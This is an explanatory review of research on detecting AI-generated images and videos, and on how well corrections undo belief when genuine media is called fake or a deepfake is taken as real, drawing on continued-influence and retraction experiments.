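# Do corrections work when real media is called AI-generated or fakes are taken as real?

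## The two kinds of error and what a correction has to undo

Synthetic media are images, audio recordings and videos that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which appears to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Synthetic media now circulate alongside ordinary photographs and recordings, often unlabelled, so viewers have to judge for themselves which are synthetic, and some get it wrong. Fact-checkers, journalists and platforms try to correct these mistakes, and researchers study how much of the mistaken belief remains afterwards.

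An item is either real or fake, and a viewer takes it to be either real or fake. That gives four outcomes:

| | Viewer judges it real | Viewer judges it fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Real item** | Correct | False positive: the viewer dismisses genuine evidence |
| **Fake item** | Miss: the viewer believes a fabrication | Correct |

Both errors are misattributions, meaning wrong judgements about where an item came from. A false positive occurs when a person, detection software or a platform label marks a real item as AI-generated. The term comes from testing, and the condition being tested for here is fakery. A miss, which is taking a fake as real, leaves someone believing in an event that didn't happen, while a false positive leads them to reject one that did. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. Someone who distrusts every striking video will never fall for a fake one, but will also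 reject the genuine ones.

### How often people make each error

Both errors are common because people can barely tell real from synthetic on difficult material. In Pavão's (2025) *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people played 233 sessions of a web game, labelling 20 images per session as "real" or "AI". The real pictures were all of men and women and came from a public collection of captioned web images. Pavão fed their captions to the image generator Midjourney, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Players were right 53.76% of the time, a little better than guessing. They labelled about 44% of the real photographs "AI" and about 48% of the synthetic images "real".

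Hand-picking makes this a test of hard cases, as Pavão acknowledges, though people who post synthetic portraits presumably choose their best ones too. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used newer generators and did not hand-pick images. They paired 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes (dented cars, spoiled food, receipts) with synthetic versions from six generators, and showed 20 images to each of 136 lay participants. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but participants caught 93.0% of the images from the weakest generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, and only 51.0% and 48.5% of those from the two strongest, Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

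Participants in that experiment made the two errors at almost the same rate, rejecting 35.8% of the real images and missing 34.6% of the fakes. But the balance varied with the subject, so people's level of suspicion does not seem to be fixed. Participants rejected 51.3% of real receipts and missed only 29.1% of fake ones, while for damaged electronics they rejected 31.2% of the real images and missed 43.1% of the fakes.

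According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. This fits the strongest generators but is too pessimistic as a general rule. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 produced in July 2025, and the average score was 85.2%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that, in the same human data, people in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. They attribute the high overall score partly to the narrow task, one clean portrait at a time, and perhaps partly to people learning the signs of AI generation.

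So far, better video generators have mainly led people to take more fakes as real. In *DF26* (2026), student volunteers labelled videos from three collections and recognised about three quarters of the real videos in each. On fakes, they scored 74.5% and 69.8% in the two comparison collections but 52.6% in the new one. People also often take real videos as fake. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) recognised only 64% of authentic clips, and its authors suspect that knowing AI clips may be present is enough to make real footage look synthetic.

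This suspicion also appears outside the laboratory. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether posts are real. On 285 posts with a known answer, members were right 72.3% of the time. They flagged 55 of the 166 real posts as AI and missed 24 of the 119 synthetic ones, and the odds of their misjudging a real post grew by roughly 16% a month. The forum's members are not typical viewers, but they are the sort of people who comment "this is AI" on other people's photographs.

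The number of errors of each kind also depends on how many images are real and how many are synthetic. If 100 of 1,000 photographs are synthetic and viewers err at the rates that Tan and colleagues measured, they will dismiss about 322 real photographs and accept about 35 fakes. The first figure is probably too high for everyday life, since experiments make viewers more suspicious than they are in ordinary scrolling. Still, as long as most images are real, viewers will dismiss many real photographs even at a modest false-positive rate.

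### Origin, event and person

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used actors to make a video in which a local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. They made a genuine version and a face-swapped one, then asked viewers separately whether the official was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. A correction of this video may change three things: what viewers believe about its origin, what they believe about the event it shows, and their attitude to the person in it.

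When a viewer accepts that a fake video is fake, their belief about its origin has changed completely, but their belief about the bribe may not have changed. That can be reasonable if, for example, they had already read about unexplained payments into the official's bank account. Or they may instead still be relying on the confession, despite accepting that it is fake. Researchers cannot distinguish these two viewers by asking only "is he guilty?" Proving that a video is fake also does not prove that the official is innocent. Clark and Lewandowsky labelled the midpoint of their guilt scale "impossible to say" because that is the proper answer for someone left with no evidence either way.

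Viewers can also be right about a recording's origin but wrong about the event. If the recording is genuine but the official was working with the police and said those words to draw out a criminal, viewers should stop believing in the bribe but keep believing that the video is real. Similar errors happen all the time, usually because of a false caption. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted about 150,000 posts on X to which users had proposed corrective notes. Authentic material in a misleading context made up 60.2% of the image posts and 75.6% of the video posts. AI-generated material made up 16.3% and 12.8%, and its volume was rising. "This footage is authentic" therefore corrects only beliefs about origin and leaves open where, when and why someone shot the footage.

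Of the three, attitude depends least on whether the viewer thinks the video is real. A viewer may accept that the video is fake and that no bribe took place, and still feel uneasy about the official at the next election. A loyal supporter may believe a genuine confession and like the official as much as before.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) measured something close to all three in one experiment, without any correction. Each of 802 Austrians saw one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission: an authentic interview clip, the same clip with a false caption, a crude re-edit, or a deepfake. The three misleading posts all claimed that she mainly welcomes Christian refugees. The deepfake was the least credible post, at 2.37 on a seven-point scale against 3.78 for the authentic clip, so measuring credibility alone would have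 suggested that it failed. Yet compared with people who saw the authentic clip, its viewers believed more strongly that she favours Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47) and rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The crude re-edit also strengthened the false belief, to 4.25, but with no statistically clear change in how people rated her. The harm was limited, because these shifts were roughly half to three quarters of a point and belief in three other false statements did not change.

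*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports, from an experiment with fabricated political speeches, that the same split can appear after a fact-check.

If the bribery video is genuine and the official has persuaded people that it is a deepfake, a correction has to restore trust in the recording, then belief in the bribe, and then perhaps a lower opinion of the official, who has gained sympathy as the supposed victim of a forgery. Viewers have to accept evidence they had dismissed, whereas debunking a fake requires them to dismiss evidence they had accepted. There is no obvious reason why people should be equally good at both, so results for one should not be assumed to apply to the other.

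### Warnings, retractions and fuller corrections

A warning reaches people before they see an item, and a correction reaches them afterwards and tells them that an earlier claim or judgement was wrong. Warnings can be general or specific. Clark and Lewandowsky used a general warning in one condition, telling people only to be aware that deepfake videos exist. In another they used a specific warning, telling people that this particular video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A general warning casts doubt even on real items that nobody has examined.

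A label on a social media post is a warning for people who read it before watching the video and a correction for people who watched before the platform added it. Labels may draw on a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that states how it was made and edited, or on a watermark, which is a signal that a generator embeds in its output so that software can recognise it later. Labelling some items may also lead people to trust unlabelled items more, which is called the implied truth effect.

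Corrections also differ in how much information they give. A retraction only withdraws the earlier information, such as "the video of the official is a deepfake". A fuller correction also gives the true account, for example that a rival's campaign worker filmed an actor and swapped in the official's face, and that the official spent that evening at a council meeting forty miles away. When a genuine video is called fake, a retraction would be "the claim that this video is fake is wrong". A fuller correction would also include the original file, testimony from the person who shot it and a second recording from across the room.

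One reason to expect a difference is that people try to keep a complete story in mind. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe this account in *Did he or didn't he?* with the standard example of a warehouse fire. Retracting the supposed cause leaves the fire unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. Naming another cause, such as arson, completes the story. Telling viewers that a video of an official confessing is a deepfake may leave a similar gap, since they still want to know why anyone would fake a confession by this particular official.

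### The group that never saw the item

To tell whether part of an error has survived its correction, researchers need to know what people would have believed if they had never seen the item. This takes three groups. One sees the item without a correction, another sees the item and then the correction, and a third never sees the item. Mickelberg and colleagues used this design with written statements about a fictitious man called John. Some participants read about a bad act and then its retraction, some read about the act with no retraction, and some read a neutral statement instead.

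Let *U* be the average belief in the uncorrected group, *C* the average in the corrected group and *N* the average among people who never saw the item. The share of the item's effect that survives is then

(*C* − *N*) / (*U* − *N*).

Some invented numbers show why *N* is indispensable. On a seven-point scale of the official's guilt, suppose the uncorrected group averages 5 and the corrected group averages 3. If people who never saw the video average 2, a third of its effect has survived. If they average 3, because the official already had a poor reputation, nothing has survived and the correction did all that anyone could ask of it. The drop from 5 to 3 is identical in the two cases. (When *U* and *N* lie close together the ratio becomes unstable, and the plain difference *C* − *N* is safer.)

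Researchers have to assign people to groups at random. People who missed a political video in real life probably follow politics less than those who saw it, so their opinions of the official would differ even if the video had no effect. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had no proper control group of this kind and compared warned viewers only with unwarned ones. In their own bribery experiments, the control group watched the same bar scene with the noise of a slot machine drowning out the incriminating words.

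What remains above the baseline is often the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information in their reasoning after it has been corrected, even when they accept the correction. For example, a viewer might agree that the bribery video is a deepfake but still mention the bribe when asked why the official's party lost the council. Researchers ask about the correction as well as the event to distinguish such viewers from people who never believed the correction. A corrected belief can also partly return as the days pass, which is called belief regression, and a single questionnaire straight after the correction will miss it.

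When someone falsely calls a real video fake, the accusation is what misleads people. A correction should therefore be judged by comparing people who received it with people who saw the video and never heard the accusation. The person on camera usually has the most to gain from such an accusation. In their law review article *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a person gets by falsely claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake. They argued that this benefit grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that videos can be faked are more willing to believe an official who says a particular video is fake.

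## How far a correction ought to move belief

Comparing a corrected group with people who never saw the item shows how much of a false belief remains after the correction, but not how much of it is reasonable to keep. Someone who doubts the fact-checker has reason to keep part of the belief, and someone who trusts the fact-checker completely may have other reasons to hold it. Probability theory gives a standard for distinguishing these reasonable cases from mistakes.

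### What a "fake" label should do

Take the video of the official in the bar again. Let *p* be the probability, in a viewer's judgement, that the video is authentic. The viewer's belief that the official took a bribe should then be

P(event) = *p* × P(event if authentic) + (1 − *p*) × P(event if fake).

Suppose the viewer thinks a bribe is 90% likely if the video is authentic, allowing for an innocent explanation, and 20% likely if it is fake, because they had already heard rumours.

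| What the viewer has been told | *p* | Calculation | Belief in the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video is fake, from a source they trust | 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.18 | 27% |
| The video is fake, from a source they half trust | 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.12 | 48% |
| The "fake" label was wrong, from a source they trust | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.02 | 83% |

A viewer who is certain the video is fake should still put the chance of a bribe at 20%, because showing that a video is fake does not show that the event did not happen. Evidence against the bribe has to come from elsewhere, such as the official's bank records.

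The formula also limits how much any label should change belief. In this example, the viewer's belief in the bribe is 70 points higher if the video is real than if it is fake, so each ten-point fall in *p* should lower that belief by seven points. If the viewer already thought the bribe 80% likely without the video, the same fall should lower it by only one point, and a viewer who responded correctly would seem stubborn in an experiment.

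How far *p* should fall depends on how often the labeller is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. A viewer who starts at *p* = 0.9 holds odds of nine to one that the video is authentic. If the labeller flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real videos, a "fake" label is nine times as likely on a fake as on a real video. The odds should therefore drop to one to one, leaving the viewer undecided about the video, and belief in the bribe should drop to 55%. To bring *p* down to 0.1, the label would have to be 81 times as likely on a fake as on a real video.

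This complicates the previous section's measure of survival. Suppose belief is 83% among uncorrected viewers and 20% among people who never saw the video. By that measure, 11% of the video's effect survives in viewers who trust the label and 44% in viewers who half trust it, even though neither group has reasoned incorrectly.

### The case that continued influence is reasonable

Psychologists have usually treated continued influence as a bias. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, object that this assumes readers know the retraction is true, when they only have two people contradicting each other. They gave 101 participants short news reports, including one in which a police officer gives the cause of an accident. For some participants the same source later withdrew the claim, and for others a different source did.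 They also asked participants how likely a reliable or an unreliable source would be to make each statement, and used the answers to calculate how strongly participants should believe the claim given their own assumptions.

The calculated belief stayed above its starting point after the retraction because the two statements are not independent. Whoever speaks second already knows what the first person said. A contradiction should then partly lower trust in the speakers and only partly cancel the claim.

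It is less clear whether people keep believing for that reason. The participants showed the usual continued influence when they rated statements about the reports. But when the researchers asked them directly for a probability, they gave lower figures than their own assumptions implied. The journal article that followed, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), adds that many people accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could do the calculation.

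A sharper test of whether continued influence is reasonable is to vary the credibility of the two sources. If it is reasonable, it should appear only when the original source is more credible than the retracting one. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) tested this in two experiments with 151 and 146 participants, reported in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*. Continued influence was strong when the original source was more credible and absent when it was less credible, as the rational account predicts. In the second experiment, though, it also appeared when the sources were equally credible, at more than half a standard deviation above the control group. The researchers conclude that the effect is partly rational and partly a memory error.

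A later experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) told 435 readers whether each statement came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, either just before the statement or after it. Credibility affected the readers' final judgements only when they learned it beforehand. A rational reader would have used it in both cases, because learning the source later doesn't make a blogger's claim any stronger.

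Some corrections return belief to its starting level. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025), 200 American Democrats and Republicans read that a prosecutor had accused a fictional politician of taking a bribe, and then that a second prosecutor denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about eight points out of 100 after the accusation and returned to where it began after the denial, whichever party the politician belonged to. On average, final beliefs also matched what each participant's own assumptions implied. However, such a small rise makes it hard to detect any lingering effect of the accusation, and participants answered the same question three times, which may have drawn them back to their first answer.

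### Retractions without any doubt about the source

In all these experiments, how far a correction should have moved belief depended on what each reader thought of the sources. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) designed a task that removes this uncertainty. A computer picks a "truth ball", yellow or blue with equal probability, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue. Participants estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. The computer draws a ball, shows its colour but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball, and puts it back.

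Two more steps follow these two draws. At each, the computer either draws again or picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. If it was the truth ball, the participant knows the answer and the round ends. If it was a noise ball, the participant learns only that its colour gave no information about the truth ball. The researchers count this announcement as a retraction. Participants played 32 rounds and reported a probability after every step, and accurate reports improved their chance of a higher payment.

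The right answer is easy to calculate. The chance of drawing yellow is three in five if the truth ball is yellow and two in five if it is blue, so one yellow draw should raise belief in yellow from 50% to 60%. Three different sequences should all leave it there:

- a yellow draw;
- a yellow draw, a blue draw, and a retraction of the blue one;
- a yellow draw, a blue draw, and another yellow draw.

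Gonçalves and colleagues compared beliefs after a retraction with beliefs when the retracted ball had never appeared, to test whether people treat retracted evidence as if they had never seen it. They also compared the effect of a retraction with that of a new draw of the opposite colour, to test whether a retraction changes beliefs as much as equally informative new evidence.

Retractions fell short on both comparisons. The study had 1,212 participants across all its variants, and 366 of them took the basic version, 211 through the recruitment platform Mechanical Turk in 2020 and 155 through Prolific in 2024. In the basic version, a new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points less, or about half as far. On the log-odds scale the researchers used for their main analysis, the shortfall was about 55%. Beliefs after a retraction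 also remained 3.2 points away from where they stood when the retracted ball had never appeared. The results on the two platforms were almost the same, and about 70% of participants individually responded less to retractions.

These movements are small because one draw is weak evidence. The important result is the proportion of the effect that survives correction, though it may not be exactly half for a vivid video confession.

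### Why retractions are harder to use

The explanation that Gonçalves and colleagues propose is that a retraction is information about information. The colour of a ball bears directly on the question. The news that a ball was noise helps only in combination with its colour, so participants have to work out what they had concluded from that ball and then undo it. Three measurements fit this account:

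- **Response time.** Participants took roughly 6% to 10% longer over a retraction, depending on the comparison.
- **Accuracy.** Their answers were further from the correct probability, by almost three points compared with never having seen the retracted ball and by just over one point compared with an equivalent new draw.
- **Variability.** The same person's answers to equivalent sequences varied more, by over a third.

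Slow, inaccurate and scattered answers are only indirect signs of difficulty, and the researchers added this hypothesis after registering their first experiment. Another result makes the hypothesis more convincing, because the shortfall compared with a new draw shrank to 35–40% when the computer retracted the most recent draw and participants only had to go back to their previous answer.

The design also excludes most of the usual explanations for failed corrections. Forgetting cannot be the cause, because every earlier draw stayed on the screen. Political loyalty and distrust cannot explain it either, because yellow balls have no political meaning and the computer's announcements were always true. Confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits one's beliefs, did affect how participants used new draws, but they gave less weight to retractions that supported their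 current view than to those that contradicted it.

Variants of the task tested other explanations for the shortfall. It was the same among 204 participants who reported their beliefs only at the end of each round, so reluctance to abandon a stated belief does not explain it. Confusion about the rules does not explain it either, because the effect was as strong or slightly stronger among participants who had clearly understood them. Another 164 participants read, with each retraction, that a noise ball is uninformative and that they should ignore having seen it, but this made no statistically significant difference. Gonçalves and colleagues still expect memory and motivated reasoning to add to the difficulty outside the laboratory.

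### How the corrector chooses what to correct

Leftover belief can also be rational for a reason unrelated to trust, which is how the corrector picks items. The computer in the urn task chose a draw to check without regard to whether it was noise. A host could instead look at the draws and always point out a noise ball if there is one.

A participant who has seen two yellow draws should be 69% confident in yellow. If the computer checks one of those balls at random and finds that it is noise, confidence should fall to 60%. If the host identifies the same ball as noise, confidence should fall only to 67%, because the host passed over the other yellow ball, and that makes the other ball more likely to be the truth ball. An experimenter who expected 60% in both cases would wrongly record continued influence in a participant who had reasoned correctly.

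Fact-checkers resemble the host more than the computer, because they mostly go looking for false claims. If a fact-checker debunks one video of a protest and says nothing about another, viewers have some reason to trust the second video more. So in ordinary experiments, part of the continued influence may be a sensible inference from what the corrector left alone, and part may be justified doubt about the corrector. People still under-react in the urn task, which removes both, so rational caution cannot be the whole explanation. But that result doesn't measure how much of the leftover belief in a particular video is error, so researchers also have to ask viewers how much they trusted the label.

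### Taking back a wrong "fake" label

When a platform wrongly labels the genuine bribery video a deepfake and then withdraws the label, a viewer who trusts the withdrawal should go from 27% to 83% confident that the official took the bribe. If they moved only half that far, they would stop at 55% and remain nearly undecided, even though the official confessed on camera.

This kind of correction may be harder still, mainly because the viewer has to undo a conclusion that itself undid an earlier one. This is an inference, since no urn experiment included a retraction of a retraction. Gonçalves and colleagues also found that, after a retraction, participants responded less to ordinary new draws and took longer over them. Viewers who have already discounted a video may be similarly slow to use what they learn next.

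Part of the shortfall could be reasonable. A platform that withdraws its own label has contradicted itself, and Madsen and colleagues found that participants rated sources as less reliable after a contradiction. A viewer who now doubts the platform's judgement might choose *p* = 0.6, which would put their belief in the bribe at 62%.

Fact-checks that verify true claims are rare, according to *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests for verification, so people also have little experience of being told that something is real. The study cites research which found that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it, and an experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than with refutations. "This video is genuine" may therefore work better than "the claim that this video is fake is false", which requires viewers to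 reason through two negations. A second recording of the same conversation should work better still, because it is direct evidence of what the official said.

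## Experiments on retracted written reports

The urn experiments show that people underuse retractions even when there is no story to follow and nobody to distrust. But most false claims come with a story. Psychologists have mainly studied corrections using short written reports in which someone names a cause or makes an accusation that later turns out to be wrong. Nearly all of these experiments test corrections of false claims, so they are weaker evidence about whether corrections can restore belief in something true.

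### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a report about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert adapted it from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow and made it well known in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read 13 short messages, one per page, without turning back. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Further messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain. Later the investigator reports that the closet was empty before the fire.

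Afterwards participants write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and then fill in a questionnaire. Ten questions test their memory of the facts, and ten require inferences, such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" Questions like these don't mention paint or gas, so participants who mention either in their answers do so unprompted. The last two questions check whether they noticed any correction.

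In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave a version of this report to 64 students in three groups. One group read the correction right after the false message, another read it near the end, and a control group read from the start that the closet was empty. The control group made an average of 1.3 inferences consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 4.0 for students who read the correction immediately and 3.5 for those who read it late. More than 90% of the students in each correction group remembered the correction.

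That experiment had no group that read the false message without a correction, so it could not show how much the correction reduced the message's effect. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added one. Among 61 students, those who read no correction made 3.88 inferences on average based on the paint and gas, and those who read the correction made 3.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group, which read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, made 1.13. By the measure of survival in the first section, about 83% of the false message's effect survived the correction.

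However, when the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. Indirect questions therefore detect an influence that a direct question would miss. They may also exaggerate it, because someone who answers "gas cylinders" when asked what could have caused the explosions may only be guessing.

A recent replication found a smaller effect than the first of the 1994 experiments. Psychologists usually report such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, put the original effect at 1.52. They translated the report into French and tested 44 people online, who divided ten points among four possible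 answers to each of six questions. People who had read the false message and its correction gave the paint-and-gas answers 21.7 of the 60 points on average. People who had never read the false message gave them 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even split. The difference is a *d* of 0.69, but with so few participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers. Its control group never read the false message, but did read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. These readers mentioned paint and gas as often as readers who had seen the original claim. The correction may have worked completely in the other group, or the denial alone may have made people think of paint and gas. If the denial alone did this, a fact-check might have a similar effect on people who never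 saw the fake.

### Why people keep using a retracted cause

Researchers have three main explanations for why people keep relying on retracted information, and all three can be true at once. Retracting the cause of an event may leave a gap in the story that people are reluctant to accept. People may also fail to remember the correction when they need it, or they may not believe whoever made it.

Johnson and Seifert included the shop across the street to test whether just having paint and gas in mind would lead people to blame them for the fire. In that group, 80% of students could say what the shop sold, but they hardly ever used it to explain the fire. People used paint and gas in their explanations only when these could plausibly have helped cause the fire.

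If people keep believing a retracted cause because they need an explanation, giving them a different one should help. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 students in four groups. Some read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall.

| What the students read | Inferences based on paint and gas | Inferences based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
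| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The retraction alone had almost no effect on students' inferences about paint and gas, while evidence of arson brought those inferences close to the level among students who had never read about the materials. However, students who read the arson evidence still referred directly to the paint and gas an average of 3.25 times without noting that they had not been there, compared with 3.71 times after the retraction alone and 0.29 times among students who had read only about arson.

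This fits the idea of a gap, since arson replaces paint and gas as the explanation for the fire. But the alternative should also help simply because petrol-soaked rags are evidence of arson, which makes an accident less likely even for a reader who doubts the retraction. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, but under either one, a fuller correction should work better than a bare retraction.

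Another possible explanation is that the false claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was corrected takes effort. Forgetting cannot fully explain the problem, because many of the students remembered the correction. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) also reports continued influence among people who remember the retraction well. It found that explaining the effect to people in advance made them rely less on outdated information, but did not stop them.

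In the arson experiment, 95% of students who read the retraction without any mention of arson remembered it, compared with 75% of those who also read about arson, yet the first group relied more on the retracted paint and gas. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain why people keep relying on retracted information. They may still fail to recall a correction when it's relevant, since someone who remembers it when asked about corrections may not think of it when asked about toxic fumes.

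An older theory held that people draw conclusions before the correction arrives and then fail to find and revise them all. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because students in the 1992 experiment who read the correction immediately had little chance to draw conclusions first, yet they made as many mistaken inferences as the others.

Distrust is the explanation closest to the rational account in the previous section. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) reviews a 2013 study by Guillory and Geraci. Participants read that a politician had taken a bribe, and then that someone denied it. Denials worked better when they came from trustworthy people, but the person's expertise made no difference. However, Guillory and Geraci treated involvement in the events as expertise, so the accused politician counted as an expert.

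Ecker and Antonio separated a source's expertise from its trustworthiness more carefully. In their first experiment, 53 students read short news stories, including one that blamed a mining company for mass fish deaths in a river. A named person then denied that the mine had caused any contamination. The researchers had asked other people to rate possible sources for each denial, such as a water department biologist or a mine employee, and used the ratings to vary the two qualities independently.

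Across two experiments, the source's trustworthiness again affected whether retractions worked, but its expertise did not. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect. For someone exposing a fake video, a reputation for honesty may therefore matter more than technical skill. That may not hold for every subject, because *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that both expertise and integrity increased belief in corrections of scientific claims. Expertise probably matters more when readers know they cannot judge the evidence themselves.

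Distrust of retractions explains only part of the continued influence effect, although some researchers have suggested that the effect occurs only in people who reject the retraction. Ecker and Antonio found that people who believed a retraction less relied more on the original claim, but they also found substantial continued influence after retractions that participants rated as highly credible.

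### How much corrections achieve

Corrections look more effective in other experiments than in the warehouse fire one. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, which averaged effects across studies, found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation by a *d* of 1.14 to 1.33, a very large effect. At 1.14, about 87% of people who have not read a correction believe the false claim more strongly than the average person who has. Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis found that misinformation still had some influence after a correction. Laurent and colleagues describe this influence as generally small and dependent on several conditions.

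Those two findings are compatible, because a correction can greatly reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it. A later meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), seemed to contradict them. It combined 205 effects from 74 research reports with 60,861 participants, all concerning false claims about science, such as the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful" (*d* = 0.19, 95% CI −0.06 to 0.43). After they corrected some coding errors, the dataset had 245 effects and the average fell to 0.11 (CI −0.04 to 0.26).

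Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this near-zero average came from pooling two different quantities. In the notation of the first section, the correction effect, *U* − *C*, measures how far belief falls after a correction. The persistence effect, *C* − *N*, measures how far belief remains above that of people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effect a minus sign and averaged the two.

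Suppose belief in the official's bribe averages 5 among people who saw the fake video without a correction, 3 among people who also read the correction and 1 among people who never saw the video. The correction effect is 2 and the persistence effect is also 2. Because the persistence effect is counted as negative, the two average zero, even though the correction removed half of the video's effect. A correction that removed none of it would score −2.

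Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4* on the blog Data Colada, made the same objection and analysed the two quantities separately. On average, corrections reduced belief by *d* = 0.48, and the belief that persisted was *d* = 0.39. Simmons advises against citing either average because the studies behind them differ so much. The averages also come partly from different experiments, so they are not a reliable guide to the share of the effect that corrections removed, which at face value would be a little over half.

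Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had never claimed corrections have no effect, and gave the correction effect as 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They had used "debunking" to mean removing a false belief, not just weakening it. They had combined the two quantities partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both, and they were mainly interested in what makes corrections work better or worse.

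Chan and Albarracín also pointed out that selective publication could make both of their critics' separate averages too high. The pattern of published results suggests that researchers who study corrections may leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where little persisted. Chan and Albarracín found that the combined data looked more balanced, but this is weak reassurance because two sets of results with opposite distortions would look balanced when combined, even if both distortions remained.

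The two sides also disagreed about how other researchers had read the 2023 article. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of 52 citing papers used it as evidence that corrections of scientific misinformation have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracín counted only six. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed the main results, so the main dispute is over what the average means. Butler and colleagues are right that corrections of scientific claims reduce belief on average, though the reduction is much smaller than the 2017 figures suggested.

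An older worry was that corrections might backfire and leave people more convinced of the false claim. One proposed reason was that a correction repeats the claim, which makes it more familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem true. Backfire effects have mostly failed to replicate. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) cites several rigorous studies that looked for this kind of backfire and did not find it. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to avoid naming the claim they are correcting.

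### Accusations against people

A deepfake usually shows a person doing something discreditable, so experiments on retracted accusations are a closer comparison than those on retracted causes of a fire. The results for accusations are less consistent. In a study by Mickelberg and colleagues, participants read that a man called John had kicked his dog, and then that he had not. The study found continued influence in one of its three experiments, while participants in the other two discounted the accusation completely. An earlier study found no continued influence in any of its four experiments, though the way it asked for ratings may have hidden the effect.

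Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) found the effect repeatedly in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They invented a large set of candidates and gave each a short biography and two mock social media posts. For some candidates, one post accused them of misconduct and the next refuted the accusation with facts. Others were accused without a refutation, and the rest had two neutral posts on similar topics. Every participant saw all three kinds of candidate, and the researchers varied which candidates received the accusations.

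Participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation lower than candidates with no accusation, by a *d* of 0.56 among 437 participants in the first experiment and 0.50 among 517 in the second. About half an hour later the difference had fallen to 0.27 in both experiments, and in the second it was still 0.27 two days later. Participants were also less likely to choose the accused candidates in a mock vote. Even after the refutation, they rated these candidates lower than they had before reading either post.

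Memory again explains little of this. After two days, participants remembered the accusations better than the refutations, but the lower ratings persisted even when they correctly recognised both. The immediate effect was stronger among people who were younger, said they relied on intuition or knew less about digital media. Political orientation made no difference, though the posts gave few clues about the candidates' parties.

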